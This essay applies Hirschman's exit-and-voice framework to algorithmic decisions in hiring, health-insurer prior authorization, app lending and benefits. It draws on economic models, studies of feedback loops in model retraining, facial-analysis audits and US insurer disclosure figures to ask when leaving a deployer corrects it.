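# Exit and voice as checks on AI decisions: when leaving works and when complaint is needed

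## Leaving and complaining as two checks on a decision-maker

Exit and voice are two ways to respond to an organisation that has treated someone badly. Exit means leaving, as when a customer shops elsewhere, a member resigns or a worker takes another job. Voice means objecting, by complaint, appeal, protest or lawsuit, in the hope that the organisation will change. The economist Albert Hirschman compared the two in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which examines why firms, parties and states decline and how they can recover. Employers, insurers and lenders now use software to decide, or help decide, whom to hire, which treatments to pay for and what price to charge, so exit and voice are also relevant to how people can correct bad decisions involving an algorithm.

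Two invented but ordinary cases show who is involved. In the first, a woman applies for an office job at a warehouse by uploading a CV and filling in an online questionnaire. A program scores both, and she gets a rejection email the same night. In the second, a man's doctor wants him to have a spinal operation, which his health insurer will pay for only if it approves it first. Software compares the doctor's request with the insurer's criteria, and the man gets a letter of refusal.

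The applicant and the patient are decision subjects, the people a decision is about. The employer and the insurer are deployers, organisations that use an algorithm to make decisions. Deployers often buy their software from a vendor, a company that builds such tools and sells them to many deployers. The user is whoever operates the system and gives it instructions. Here, the users are the recruiter who sets the cut-off score and the insurer's reviewer who works from the program's recommendation. One person can have different roles with different systems. If the applicant polished her CV with a chatbot, she was the chatbot's user before she became the subject of the employer's screening tool.

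The applicant pays nobody. The employer pays the vendor and would pay her if it hired her, so she is a would-be supplier to the employer, perhaps one of several hundred for the post. The patient pays his insurer through premiums, though in the United States an employer often picks the plan and pays much of the premium. The insurer pays the vendor and would have to pay the hospital if it approved the operation, so a refusal saves it money, at least in the short run. Neither the applicant nor the patient pays the vendor, which may not know that either of them exists.

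Holding a decision-maker accountable means making it answer for a decision and face consequences if the decision was wrong. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, Bovens (2007) defines accountability more strictly. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an audit office, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Unlike some scholars, Bovens includes consequences in the definition, because without them an account is only information that the actor chose to share. The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and the forum need not impose them itself. For example, parliament may punish a fault that an ombudsman has exposed. By this standard, an insurer that published its criteria for refusing treatment would be more transparent but no more accountable,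 unless somebody could question it about them.

Exit and voice each provide half of a check on a decision-maker. A customer who leaves penalizes the decision-maker but gets no explanation, while one who complains asks for an explanation but imposes hardly any penalty unless something backs the complaint.

Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, distinguish two models of who has a right to hold the powerful to account. The "delegation" model gives that right to those who entrusted the power-holder with its power, while the "participation" model gives it to those affected by the power-holder's actions. They had states in mind, but the distinction also applies here. Under the delegation model, the vendor answers to the employer, which hired it, and the employer's managers answer to its owners. The applicant entrusted no one with power, so she has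 a claim only under the participation model, because the decision affects her.

### How a firm slips and recovers

Hirschman started from the assumption that every firm sometimes lets its standards slip, for accidental reasons that managers could fix if they paid attention. Economists had taken little interest in this because they presumed a better firm would replace the declining one. Hirschman thought the replacement wasteful and asked what might bring the first firm's managers back to their earlier effort. One possibility is exit, in which customers leave, revenue drops, and managers look for the cause. The other is voice, which Hirschman defined as "any attempt at all to change, rather than to escape from" an objectionable state of affairs. Exit is a yes-or-no act, while voice ranges, in Hirschman's words, "all the way from faint grumbling to violent protest".

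Whether a firm recovers from a decline depends partly on how many customers leave and how fast. If no customers notice the decline, managers get no warning. If all of them notice and leave at once, the firm fails before it can fix the problem. To recover, a firm needs some alert customers, whose departure prompts managers to look for a remedy, and some inert ones, who keep paying while the remedy takes effect. Hirschman concluded that a market in which every buyer was vigilant would correct firms less well than one in which some buyers were less alert. He also saw that exit can fail entirely as a check when rival firms share a defect and merely trade disappointed customers with one another.

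Exit also gives a decision-maker little detail about what went wrong. *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, a discussion of Hirschman's ideas in health policy, notes that a firm may not learn from a departure what disgusted the customer, whereas voice "is rich in information". An insurer that loses two thousand members in a year cannot tell from the number whether they left because of premiums, the list of hospitals or refused operations. A letter from one angry patient explains at least that patient's reason.

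### The railway that competition did not improve

The book grew out of a case Hirschman came across while studying development projects. In the 1960s the Nigerian railway carried peanuts from the north of the country to ports some eight hundred miles away, a distance over which trains should easily beat lorries. Yet the railway was losing business to lorries and was not improving. Hirschman proposed that competition was part of the reason. The shippers with most cause to protest had switched to lorries, and the lost revenue hardly troubled the railway's managers because they expected the national treasury to cover their losses. Without lorries, those shippers would have complained, and their complaints would have reached politicians with power over the managers. A reader objected that this explanation must rest on many hidden assumptions, and Hirschman spent a year at a research centre in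 Stanford tracking them down.

In Hirschman's explanation, the railway faced less protest because dissatisfied shippers left, and a public subsidy softened the loss of their business. Both parts are needed, because a railway that depended on freight revenue might have responded well enough to that loss. Hirschman's reading of this single case is plausible, but he did not measure how shippers would have behaved without lorries. The case shows that competition can weaken a check on bad performance, but not how often it does.

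### What voice costs and what gives it force

Leaving is usually easier for the individual than complaining. It takes a decision and sometimes a little paperwork, while complaining takes time, some skill and occasionally a lawyer, and may achieve nothing. Hirschman described the choice as one between the certainty of leaving and the uncertain prospect of improvement. People therefore save their complaints for things that matter a great deal to them. They buy hundreds of products, and are much more likely to complain about a faulty car than a bad tube of toothpaste. The warehouse applicant may have sixty applications out and little reason to fight over one of them, but the patient who needs an operation has a very strong reason to fight.

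According to the political scientist Keith Dowding, Hirschman's critics thought the book neglected a second drawback of complaining, which is that a successful complaint also benefits people who did not complain. If the applicant gets the employer to fix its questionnaire, everyone who applies afterwards gains, but she may gain nothing because somebody else already has the job. Each person therefore has some reason to leave the complaining to others.

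Hirschman argued that the possibility of exit makes people less willing to complain, but gives more weight to the complaints of those who do, because the firm knows they could leave. The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder later modeled this as a simple game between a citizen and a government, which shows when the threat of leaving works.

The government has taken a benefit worth 1 from the citizen. The citizen can leave, for a payoff of E; accept the loss, for a payoff of 0; or object, which reduces the citizen's eventual payoff by c. If the citizen objects, the government can return the benefit or ignore the objection. If it ignores the objection, the citizen chooses again between leaving and staying. Having the citizen stay is worth L to the government.

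If E is below zero, the citizen has nowhere better to go and will stay even if the government ignores the objection. The government then gets 1 + L by ignoring the objection and only L by handing the benefit back, so it never hands it back. If E is above zero, an ignored citizen leaves, and the government gets 1 instead of 1 + L. Handing the benefit back still gives it L, so it gives way only if L is greater than 1, that is, if it values keeping the citizen more than the benefit it took.

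Even then the citizen may not object. A successful objection yields 1 − c, where c is the burden of objecting, and leaving at once yields E, so the citizen objects only when E is smaller than 1 − c. If c is 0.3, objecting is worthwhile only for someone whose outside option is worth between 0 and 0.7. Below that range the government ignores the complaint, and above it the citizen leaves without complaining. A government that knew all these values would foresee a successful objection and leave the benefit alone, so in this model open complaint arises when one side has misjudged the other.

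The game and the railway story seem to contradict each other because complaints hurt the party that receives them in different ways. In the game, a complaint hurts only because the person complaining may then leave. In the railway story, Nigerian shippers with no alternative would have had the loudest and most effective voice because they would have hurt the railway's managers through politicians who could punish them. So a person who cannot leave still has some force if an outside body, such as a court, a regulator or a legislature, can penalize the decision-maker. If the person cannot leave and no such body exists, the decision-maker can safely ignore the complaint.

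Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, tested a related idea on airline passengers. They modelled voice as an informal bargain, in which the customer complains instead of leaving and the firm makes amends because it wants the customer's future business. The firm has most reason to make amends where each customer is worth a lot to it, which tends to be where it has few rivals, so the model predicts more complaints in concentrated markets. In tweets to the major American airlines, complaints rose when flights ran late, and rose most in markets where the airline flew a large share of the flights. Tweet counts are better evidence of how often people complained than of what the airlines then changed. Most of the people tweeting had also bought tickets, which gave the airlines a reason to care.

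Loyalty, the third term in Hirschman's title, is an attachment to an organisation that keeps people in it longer than a comparison of the alternatives would. Hirschman wrote that it "holds exit at bay and activates voice". Loyal members who see the organisation slipping put off leaving and look for ways to help from inside, and if they do threaten to leave, the threat carries more weight because they are reluctant to go. Critics answer that loyalty can just as easily produce silence, because managers may treat employees who object as disloyal, which leads the most devoted staff to keep quiet.

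### When the most demanding people leave first

Hirschman's best-known example of exit weakening voice concerns schools. If a public school gets worse, the parents who care most about quality and can pay move their children to private schools. The school notices the departures, but its budget does not depend on fees, so it has little financial reason to act. It has also lost the parents who could have told it precisely where it was failing. Those who remain either did not notice the decline or could not afford to leave.

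The mechanism depends on a difference in how customers respond to price and quality. When a price rises, the first buyers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. When quality falls and a better, more expensive substitute exists, the first to leave may be the people who valued the product most, because they mind the drop in quality most and the extra expense least. These customers move mainly from worse options to better ones. If a private school declines, its demanding parents have no better school to move to, so they stay and complain. Voice is therefore strongest in schools that are already good, while weaker schools lose the parents most likely to use it. Hirschman even suggested that for goods of this kind a tight monopoly could be preferable to a loose one, since it would keep demanding customers in and complaining. A firm that wants to avoid complaints will prefer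 the opposite arrangement, in which its most troublesome customers can leave but most others stay.

This tendency can reverse. In East Germany in 1989, the growing number of people leaving the country brought those who wanted to stay into the streets to demand change. Hirschman acknowledged in 1993 that exit had set off voice there and that the two had worked together.

### Where the frame has to stretch

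Hirschman defines exit in terms of customers who stop buying and members who resign. The patient roughly fits, though someone else may have chosen his plan. The applicant does not, because she was never inside the firm. Her only exit is to stop applying there, which does not reduce the firm's revenue. Loyalty is also unlikely to keep her arguing, since she has never worked for the employer.

Frey and Schneider (2020), in *Effective Voice*, met the same difficulty when they applied Hirschman to online platforms, where advertisers pay and most users do not. A user who quits one community on a platform in disgust may even benefit the company, which learns a little more about that person's tastes and can sell better-targeted advertising. They also divide voice into two kinds, which Hirschman did not. Affective voice tries to move and persuade listeners, and gets results only if they choose to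 act. Effective voice, such as a vote, has a binding result under known rules. An applicant's angry post about a hiring tool is affective voice, while an appeal to a reviewer who can reverse an insurer's refusal is effective voice.

Hirschman could also mostly assume that a disappointed customer knew the product was bad and that managers wanted to make it good again. Neither assumption is safe for the applicant and the patient, and whether exit works depends on conditions such as the subject noticing the harm and another firm deciding differently. The email to the applicant doesn't identify the answer that led to her rejection. The insurer may not consider its refusal a lapse if it saves more money by refusing than it loses when members leave.

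The applicant can complain to the employer, but the employer may be unable to change software it rents from a vendor. The vendor could change it but has no dealings with her. Only the employer can take its business away from the vendor, and it has little reason to while the people it hires do well enough, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have done.

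## The argument that leaving is enough

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Friedman (1981) defended markets in general on the grounds that people can take their business elsewhere. He argued that other employers protect employees from coercion by their current one, and that other sellers protect customers in the same way. He set two conditions, that people must be "effectively free" to enter an exchange and that they must be reasonably well informed.

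The argument has considerable merit when applied to algorithms. The warehouse applicant does not have to prove that the questionnaire misjudged her, or understand how it works. She can apply to another employer, and may have a job there before anyone at the warehouse has read a complaint. No regulator has to inspect the software, and leaving works even against faults that nobody can describe. Managers who expect people to leave may also keep standards up without anyone having to do so.

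However, this argument treats two benefits of leaving as one. Leaving protects the person who leaves if she finds something better. It corrects the deployer only if the deployer is hurt by its mistake and fixes it. Leaving can replace appeals and regulators only if it does both, because otherwise the next applicant faces the same questionnaire. Five conditions must hold for it to do both.

1. The subject notices the harm. This rules out people who never learn that a program turned them down, or that it was wrong to do so.
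2. The alternatives decide differently. This rules out markets where rival firms rent the same software or train similar models on similar records.
3. Leaving is affordable. This rules out people who would lose their doctor or their savings by moving, and people with nowhere to move to.
4. Leaving costs the deployer something. This rules out people whose custom the deployer never had or does not want.
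5. The deployer can read the signal and correct the fault. This rules out deployers that see their numbers fall without learning why, and deployers that cannot change the software.

The person who leaves needs only the first three conditions to hold. The last two determine whether the deployer then improves for everyone else, and they can fail even when people are well informed and have good alternatives.

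### What a departure costs the deployer

Suppose a deployer wrongly refuses some people and saves an amount S on each refusal. A share q of them leave. Each leaver also deters r other people, for instance by warning friends or posting a review. A customer is worth M, the profit the deployer expects from that customer over the years, in today's money. On average, then, one wrongful refusal loses the deployer q customers directly and qr indirectly, and correcting the fault pays when

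q(1 + r)M > S.

Suppose an insurer saves 2,000 dollars by wrongly refusing a treatment and expects 3,000 dollars of profit from a typical customer. If leavers deter nobody, wrongful refusals lose money only when q, the share of wrongly refused customers who leave, exceeds 2,000/3,000, or two-thirds. If each leaver deters one other person, the threshold falls to one-third. Two-thirds is a high threshold because some wrongly refused customers think the refusal was correct and so have no reason to leave.

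The inequality leaves out the cost of the repair. Suppose no partial fix is available and the insurer must spend 500,000 dollars to rebuild its software. If half of the people wrongly refused leave and each of them deters one other person, a wrongful refusal loses the insurer 3,000 dollars on average and saves it 2,000. The rebuild then pays for itself only if it prevents more than 500 wrongful refusals. A fault that affects a few dozen people with a rare disease may never cause that many, however angry those people are.

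Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out an earlier and more general version of this trade-off. They asked when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if no court enforces the promise. They assumed the most favorable conditions for exit, in which all buyers hear of any cheating at once and stop buying. Even then, the firm keeps its promise only if the profit it would lose on future sales, discounted to the present, exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. At the perfectly competitive price there is no such profit to lose, so the firm cheats. Buyers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality. To get anything better, they have to pay enough above the competitive price that the firm would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

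This is a problem for the market argument, because competition makes it easier for customers to leave but also reduces the profit a company loses when they do. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a customer who brings in 150 dollars of profit a year indefinitely is worth 3,000 dollars. If new competitors reduce that profit to 75 dollars a year, M falls to 1,500 dollars, and an insurer that saves 2,000 dollars by wrongly refusing a customer would gain even if every such customer left, unless they also put others off.

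The calculation is even less favorable for the warehouse applicant. She is not a customer, so M is zero, and no value of q makes the left side exceed even a tiny saving, such as the few minutes a recruiter gains by not rereading her application.

The patient's value to the insurer, M, can be negative. A patient with a long-term illness may cost the insurer 4,000 dollars more than he will ever pay in. If half of such patients leave after a wrongful refusal, the insurer saves 2,000 dollars per refusal on treatment and, on average, another 2,000 from the departures. Exit then rewards the insurer unless the patients who leave deter enough profitable customers. If each deterred customer is worth D, correcting the fault pays only when q(M + rD) > S. With D at 3,000 dollars, each patient who leaves would have to deter about three profitable customers.

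### When leavers take the evidence with them

Even if departures hurt the deployer, it still has to find out what to fix. If it retrains its software on its current customers' records, departures can lead it to make the wrong changes. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies this problem for services such as speech recognition. Developers usually train a model to minimize its average error, so a small group with an unusual accent counts for little and gets worse results. Some of its members stop using the service. The developer then trains the next version on data from the people who stayed, and the small group counts for even less.

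Their update rule for the size of each group is

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ(t)) + bₖ.

Here λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t, Rₖ(t) is the current model's average error on that group, and ν gives the share of users who stay, which falls as the error rises. The last term, bₖ, is the number of newcomers. After each round the developer refits the model to the current users.

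Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the rule with a deliberately crude model that gives everybody the same number. The best number is +1 for one group and −1 for the other. A person's error is the squared distance from their own best number, and the share of users who stay is e^(−error). The number that minimizes average error is the average of current users' best numbers. Suppose the +1 group starts with 180 users and the −1 group with 140, and that 100 newcomers join each group in every round.

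| Round | Users in +1 group | Users in −1 group | Model's number | Error for +1 group | Error for −1 group | Share of −1 group that stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 140 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 1.27 | 28% |
| 10 | 236 | 124 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.72 | 18% |
| 20 | 439 | 109 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.56 | 8% |

The error for the −1 group doubles in twenty rounds. By the end, almost all of the group's remaining users are newcomers who try the service once and leave. Meanwhile, total users rise from 320 to 548 and average error falls from 0.98 to 0.64, so the service improves on both of the measures the developer is most likely to watch.

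If the groups had been exactly equal, the model would have stayed at zero and served both equally badly. But with these settings, any small imbalance, even one that arises by chance, grows by about a tenth each round. Hashimoto and colleagues also simulated a sorting task with two groups of equal size and a model that began equally accurate on both. In most runs, its accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 rounds.

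Their remedy, distributionally robust optimization, trains the model against the worst plausible mixture of users instead of the actual one. The developer picks the smallest share of users that any group might make up. Training then ignores cases where the error falls below a cut-off and squares the excess for the rest, so the worst-served people count the most. Nobody has to record who belongs to which group. In the simulated sorting task, accuracy for the worse-off group stayed at about 80 per cent.

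Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the method on people, using autocomplete programs trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Online workers retyped tweets with the programs' help and gave 1,000 responses on how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the program. In rounds simulated from those answers, robust training raised the median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with a slight loss for the other group. Because the workers only reported whether they would stay, this supports the remedy more than it proves the spiral happens. Hashimoto and colleagues also judged the method unsuitable for loans or admissions, because the badly served cases it picks out may not match the groups that have historically suffered discrimination.

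A study of a commercial music service gives better evidence that poorly served users leave. In *Stay or Stray*, Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) analysed about 410 million interactions and counted a listener as gone after 30 days without activity. Nearly half of the listeners who mostly played niche music left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly played popular music. Niche listeners may leave for other reasons, so the gap alone does not show that poor recommendations drove them out.

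Shashidhar and colleagues also proved that, in their own two-group model, the smaller group disappears once the larger group's share of users passes a threshold, and that the threshold is lower when the software has trouble telling the groups apart. The threshold can also move. In one simulation with an even split, both groups became more active at first, so a check in the early rounds would have found nothing wrong. The threshold then fell from 0.53 to 0.49, and one group dwindled away.

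All this assumes a single service, and a second one can change the outcome. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) models groups that drift towards whichever service makes the fewest errors on them, while each service refits to its own users. Total error never rises, and in the stable outcomes each group generally settles with one service. In the example above, a second service could take in the −1 group and fit it perfectly, leaving both groups with no error. This is the best theoretical support for the market argument, because firms learn who needs what when users leave. But when Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups and added services one by one, total error fell while some groups ended up worse off than before.

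Whether leaving works also depends on how readily people move. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, added loyalty and habit to a similar model. They proved that when people follow a fixed preference at least half the time, services can end up fitted to their own users and arbitrarily bad for everyone else. Someone who leaves a deployer may then fare no better with a rival, even one whose model is different, because that model was never fitted to people like them.

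Narang and colleagues found that services could largely fix this by training on one another's answers. In a test that involved predicting from census records whether someone had a job, one service's accuracy across the whole population rose from about 60 to 78 per cent, within a point or so of a model trained on everybody. But insurers and employers rarely let rivals query their systems, and a firm that copies others' answers also copies their mistakes.

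A music service has some record of the listeners it disappointed, but an employer has no record of how its rejected applicants would have done. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop of computer scientists, economists and lawyers, mentions that lenders can get around this problem in credit scoring by approving everyone above the cut-off and a random selection of those below it. A lender that did so would learn which of those selected applicants it would have been wrong to refuse. It would also lose money on some of the loans, and applicants leaving for other lenders would not force it to try this.

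### Borrowers and claimants with nowhere else to go

Friedman's argument relies on people being able to refuse any particular deal. *milton friedman elegant tombstones* (2012), a critique posted on an economics blog, objects that this is too weak, because an exchange is truly voluntary only if people have "freedom not to enter into any exchange at all". For example, someone who must borrow money this week can turn down any one lender but not all of them.

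*How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (Ramesh, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 29 people in India on low and middle incomes who had used instant-loan apps. The apps lend small sums, often between 7 and 1,500 dollars, and use machine learning on data from the borrower's phone to decide who gets a loan. Banks had asked these borrowers for documents many did not have. Local moneylenders charged heavily and harassed them, and asking relatives for money was humiliating. With an app, they could get a loan within minutes without anyone else being told.

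Lenders often deducted fees of 20 to 25 per cent before paying out a loan, and they charged interest of 15 to 35 per cent. Some harassed late payers over debts as small as 27 dollars, sending their photographs and details to friends and family. One man lost friends and his job because of this and tried to kill himself.

The borrowers mostly stayed, and few blamed the apps. One compared the app to a friend in need and said "we cannot find fault with the app". A woman whose application failed without explanation assumed she had made a typing mistake. Borrowers did move between apps, but often to repay one with a loan from another, and one had loans from four apps at once. This kind of switching doesn't punish either lender, because the first gets its money back and the second gains a customer. Gratitude also discouraged complaint, so these borrowers used neither exit nor voice as a check on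 the apps.

Twenty-nine interviews cannot show how common any of this is. Ramesh and colleagues also recruited people who had used the apps, which leaves out anyone who read the terms and decided not to borrow. Still, the apps fit the market argument, which predicts that new firms will serve people whom banks turn away. The apps gave these borrowers credit but not decent treatment, because someone whose only other options are a moneylender or an embarrassing request to an uncle can put little pressure on an app by threatening to leave.

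A state agency with no rival is a simpler case. Suppose an office that pays disability benefits uses a program to screen claims, and the program wrongly refuses one. The claimant cannot apply elsewhere. If she gives up, the office loses no revenue and keeps the money it would have paid her. M is therefore zero, while S may be years of benefit.

Friedman would probably have agreed that leaving is not always enough, since he worried that critics of a state that employs everyone would have nobody else to work for. His example of a government giving way is also a case of voice. Britain's post-war Labour government took powers to control which jobs people could accept, and repealed them after a year because, on Friedman's account, the public objected. Outside inspection can work too. Ramesh and colleagues cite an audit of tools that screen people for government benefits among the studies that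 led providers to change their systems.

### Discipline without many departures

A defender of markets can accept this arithmetic and reply that it leaves out other pressures on firms. Firms also worry about their reputation, the cost of finding staff, and new competitors, and any of these might discipline a firm that few people have left.

Reputation enters the inequality through r and D. A rejected applicant brings the employer no revenue by applying, but she and her friends may shop there. Klein and Leffler add that a firm with money sunk in its brand has more to lose, since it cannot recover that money if buyers leave. So a well-known firm should take more care than an obscure one, and a vendor unknown to applicants has little to fear from them directly.

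Hiring costs matter most where workers are scarce. If a hospital struggles to recruit nurses and each bad story puts off a good candidate, D is large and the hospital has reason to check its screening software. When several hundred people apply for one warehouse job, D is close to zero. The direct loss from rejecting a good candidate is also close to zero, because the next person on the list is probably nearly as good.

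Economists have long applied the argument from competitors to discrimination. The CCC report notes that, since Gary Becker's work in 1957, they have understood that competition weakens discrimination based on prejudice, as long as employers differ in their prejudices. Employers who turn away good workers out of dislike have to settle for worse or more expensive ones, and a rival without that dislike hires the workers they rejected.

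Screening software more often produces what economists call statistical discrimination, in which the decision-maker doesn't dislike a group but uses membership of it, or something correlated with membership, to predict how well a person will perform. The report gives a much less confident answer on how to reduce this, apart from getting better information. A rival can profit from hiring wrongly rejected applicants only if it can tell them apart from the rightly rejected, and if it could do that easily, the first employer probably could too.

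The best documented case of a firm correcting an algorithm under this kind of pressure is in facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that three companies' programs for guessing a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini retested the programs, they found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and that errors had fallen most for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still got about 31 and 23 per cent of those women wrong.

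The people in the photographs were not customers of any of these companies, so they had no business to withdraw. The pressure came from publicity and from the possibility that businesses buying the programs would choose a competitor's. According to Ramesh and colleagues, Raji and Buolamwini acknowledged that consumer awareness and competition had helped their audits. But all five companies were in the same market, and the two that had not been publicly tested had worse results. Five companies make a small sample, and those two may have differed in other ways. Still, on this evidence, competition helped once somebody had measured the fault and published it with the companies' names.

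Buolamwini and Gebru could do that because anyone could send photographs to the programs and count the mistakes. An outsider cannot check an insurer's refusals this way, because they depend on private medical records, or an employer's rejections, because nobody outside the firm sees who else applied.

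## What people can know about decisions made on them

People refused by an insurer or rejected by an employer are hardly better able than outsiders to test those decisions. To meet the condition that the subject notices the harm, the warehouse applicant would need to know four things: whether a program scored her at all, whether it scored her wrongly, whether this employer makes more such mistakes than other employers do, and which vendor built the program.

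People may know some facts about a decision and not others. A patient may be certain that his insurer was wrong and have no idea whether another insurer would have done better. Some facts also matter more than others. An applicant can leave without knowing that software was involved, but unless she knows how competitors compare, she can only guess whether moving will help, and unless she knows who supplied the software, she may be assessed by the same program again.

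### Decisions that nobody can check afterwards

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer) gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before buying, and wine, which a buyer can judge after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. Car repair is the usual example. The car runs again, but its owner cannot tell whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment.

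The seller of a credence good knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and can abuse this. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's survey *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) divides the abuses into undertreatment (selling too little), overtreatment (selling too much) and overcharging (billing for work not done). It cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also be healthier, but the gap is what one would expect if surgeons sold fewer operations to people who could judge the advice.

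A refused operation resembles undertreatment. The patient knows that the insurer refused and whether his back still hurts. But back pain can fade without surgery and persist after it, so his later health is poor evidence about whether the insurer was right. His doctor, a second expert, thinks he needs the operation. But surgeons earn money by operating and insurers save money by refusing, and the patient cannot judge between them.

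Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that prices alone will keep such experts honest if customers are alike, if customer and expert are in effect committed to each other once the diagnosis is made, and if either the customer can verify which treatment he got or the law makes the expert liable for doing too little. Suppose a garage charges 150 dollars for an adjustment that costs it 50, and 600 dollars for an engine that costs it 500. It earns 100 dollars either way, so it has no reason to lie as long as the customer can check which job it did. An insurer cannot set prices like this because it collects the same premium whether or not it later pays for a 30,000-dollar operation. The patient's protection therefore has to come from liability, which means appeals and courts.

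Unlike a dishonest mechanic, the employer doesn't know the right answer any more than the applicant does. If a similar warehouse hires her and she does well, she has some evidence that the first one was wrong, but she gets it late.

### Whether a few alert people can protect everyone else

Most people know little about most of what they buy, yet many markets serve them tolerably well. *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (Schwartz and Wilde, 1979) offers an explanation that lawyers now call the informed-minority argument. Some shoppers compare prices and terms carefully, and firms compete for them. Because a firm in a mass market cannot cheaply tell these shoppers from careless ones, it has to offer everybody the same deal. Regulators should therefore ask whether enough people are informed to keep the market competitive, rather than whether the typical buyer is informed.

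An example from Schwartz and Wilde shows how informed customers put pressure on a shop. The shop has 100 customers, half of whom can tell a good widget from a bad one that looks the same. If a share s of the 100 widgets on the shelf is good, the 50 experts all look for good ones, and the other 50 each pick a good one by luck with probability s. Together they would take 50 + 50s good widgets, but the shelf holds 100s. The shortfall is 50(1 − s), so unless every widget is good, some experts find none left and go elsewhere. Schwartz and Wilde expected shops to specialise, some in good widgets and some in bad, with prices to match.

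Estimates differ on how many alert shoppers it takes to police a market. During the American debate on disclosing interest rates, Senator Paul Douglas thought 10 per cent would be enough, while a national commission wanted between a third and a half of borrowers to know the rates. Schwartz and Wilde objected that neither had justified the number. In their own worked example, about a third of shoppers had to be alert.

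In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and recorded who opened the licence agreement. One or two shoppers in every thousand did, and most of those stayed too briefly to read more than a small part of it. In a 2009 working-paper version, they estimated that adding one term that favours buyers, for maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every informed buyer. This would probably still be true with ten times as many informed buyers.

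A software licence is a low-stakes document, and Bakos and colleagues pointed out that sellers may behave well for other reasons, such as their reputation. Shoppers also opened licences more often when the company was small or the product looked suspicious, so people do seem to look harder when they expect it to matter. They may therefore look harder at health insurance, where a bad choice can cost a great deal. But people mostly choose an insurer while they are well, when they have little interest in its rules on spinal surgery.

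More seriously, the argument works only if the firm must treat alert and careless people alike. Schwartz and Wilde acknowledged that the protection disappears if firms can tell the two apart. They contrasted mass sales with individual ones such as car sales, where a dealer has time to size up the buyer. In a study they cite, dealers quoted a poorly dressed Black man an average of $3,836 for a new car and a well-dressed one $3,754. In 1979, Schwartz and Wilde did not think such discrimination was a serious problem, partly because learning about each customer took so much effort.

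Software lets an insurer decide each patient's request separately, quickly and with little effort, using the file it already holds on that patient. Some vendors sell tools that predict whether an appeal against a refusal would succeed. An insurer that could also predict who would appeal could approve those people's requests and refuse similar ones from everybody else. This is a conjecture about what the software permits, not a finding about what insurers do. If insurers did this, the people best able to notice the problem would have their own requests approved and so would not encounter it.

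Alert people may also need different things from the rest. Schwartz and Wilde saw no reason to think that people who compare contract terms want different terms from people who don't, but in health insurance there is one. A healthy thirty-year-old who compares plans carefully will look at premiums and the list of hospitals, which will do little for someone with a rare spinal condition.

### What insurers have to reveal

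The United States has tried to let people compare insurers' use of prior authorization, the requirement that an insurer approve a treatment before paying for it. A 2024 federal rule requires insurers to publish yearly figures for Medicare Advantage (private plans, mainly for older people), Medicaid (for people on low incomes) and the plans sold on HealthCare.gov. The figures for 2025 were due by 31 March 2026, and the regulator expected people to use them when shopping for a plan. *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, gathers the figures for 14 large insurers that cover about 71 million people.

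The figures were hard to find and compare. KFF did not find any for CVS's HealthCare.gov plans, which had about 5 per cent of that market. The regulator supplied a template, but most insurers used their own formats, and some gave response times in hours while others used days. Some insurers reported one national average for their HealthCare.gov plans, which may differ from the figure for a shopper's own state.

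The percentages are also easy to misread, because insurers did not have to publish the counts behind them. Suppose two insurers of the same size each refuse 50 treatments, but the first requires approval for 1,000 and the second for 200. Their refusal rates are 5 and 25 per cent, though the second put far fewer people through the process. An earlier KFF analysis of Medicare Advantage similarly found that insurers that required approval more often refused a smaller share of requests, and that refusals per member were about the same.

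A more lenient insurer can look harsher in the figures. Some insurers waive the approval requirement for doctors whose requests they nearly always approve. The requests that remain in the figures are weaker, so the refusal rate rises. An insurer that reports overturning 0 per cent of appealed refusals may have rejected every appeal or received none.

For the man who needs a spinal operation, the worst gap is that the required figures are not broken down by type of treatment. He can learn that large insurers refused between 12 and 18 per cent of ordinary requests, depending on the market, but not how often any of them refuses surgery like his. If his employer pays the claims itself, as is the case for most workers with employer insurance, there are no public figures for his plan.

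The regulator has since tightened its guidance. Starting with the 2027 reports, a page that visitors cannot reach by ordinary navigation no longer qualifies as public, and the regulator "expects" counts but does not require them. A rule it proposed in 2026 would require counts and extend the reports to prescription drugs, but would still not require a breakdown by type of treatment. For Medicare Advantage, the administration has said it wants more detailed reporting from the 2027 plan year, although the public will not see that data for several years.

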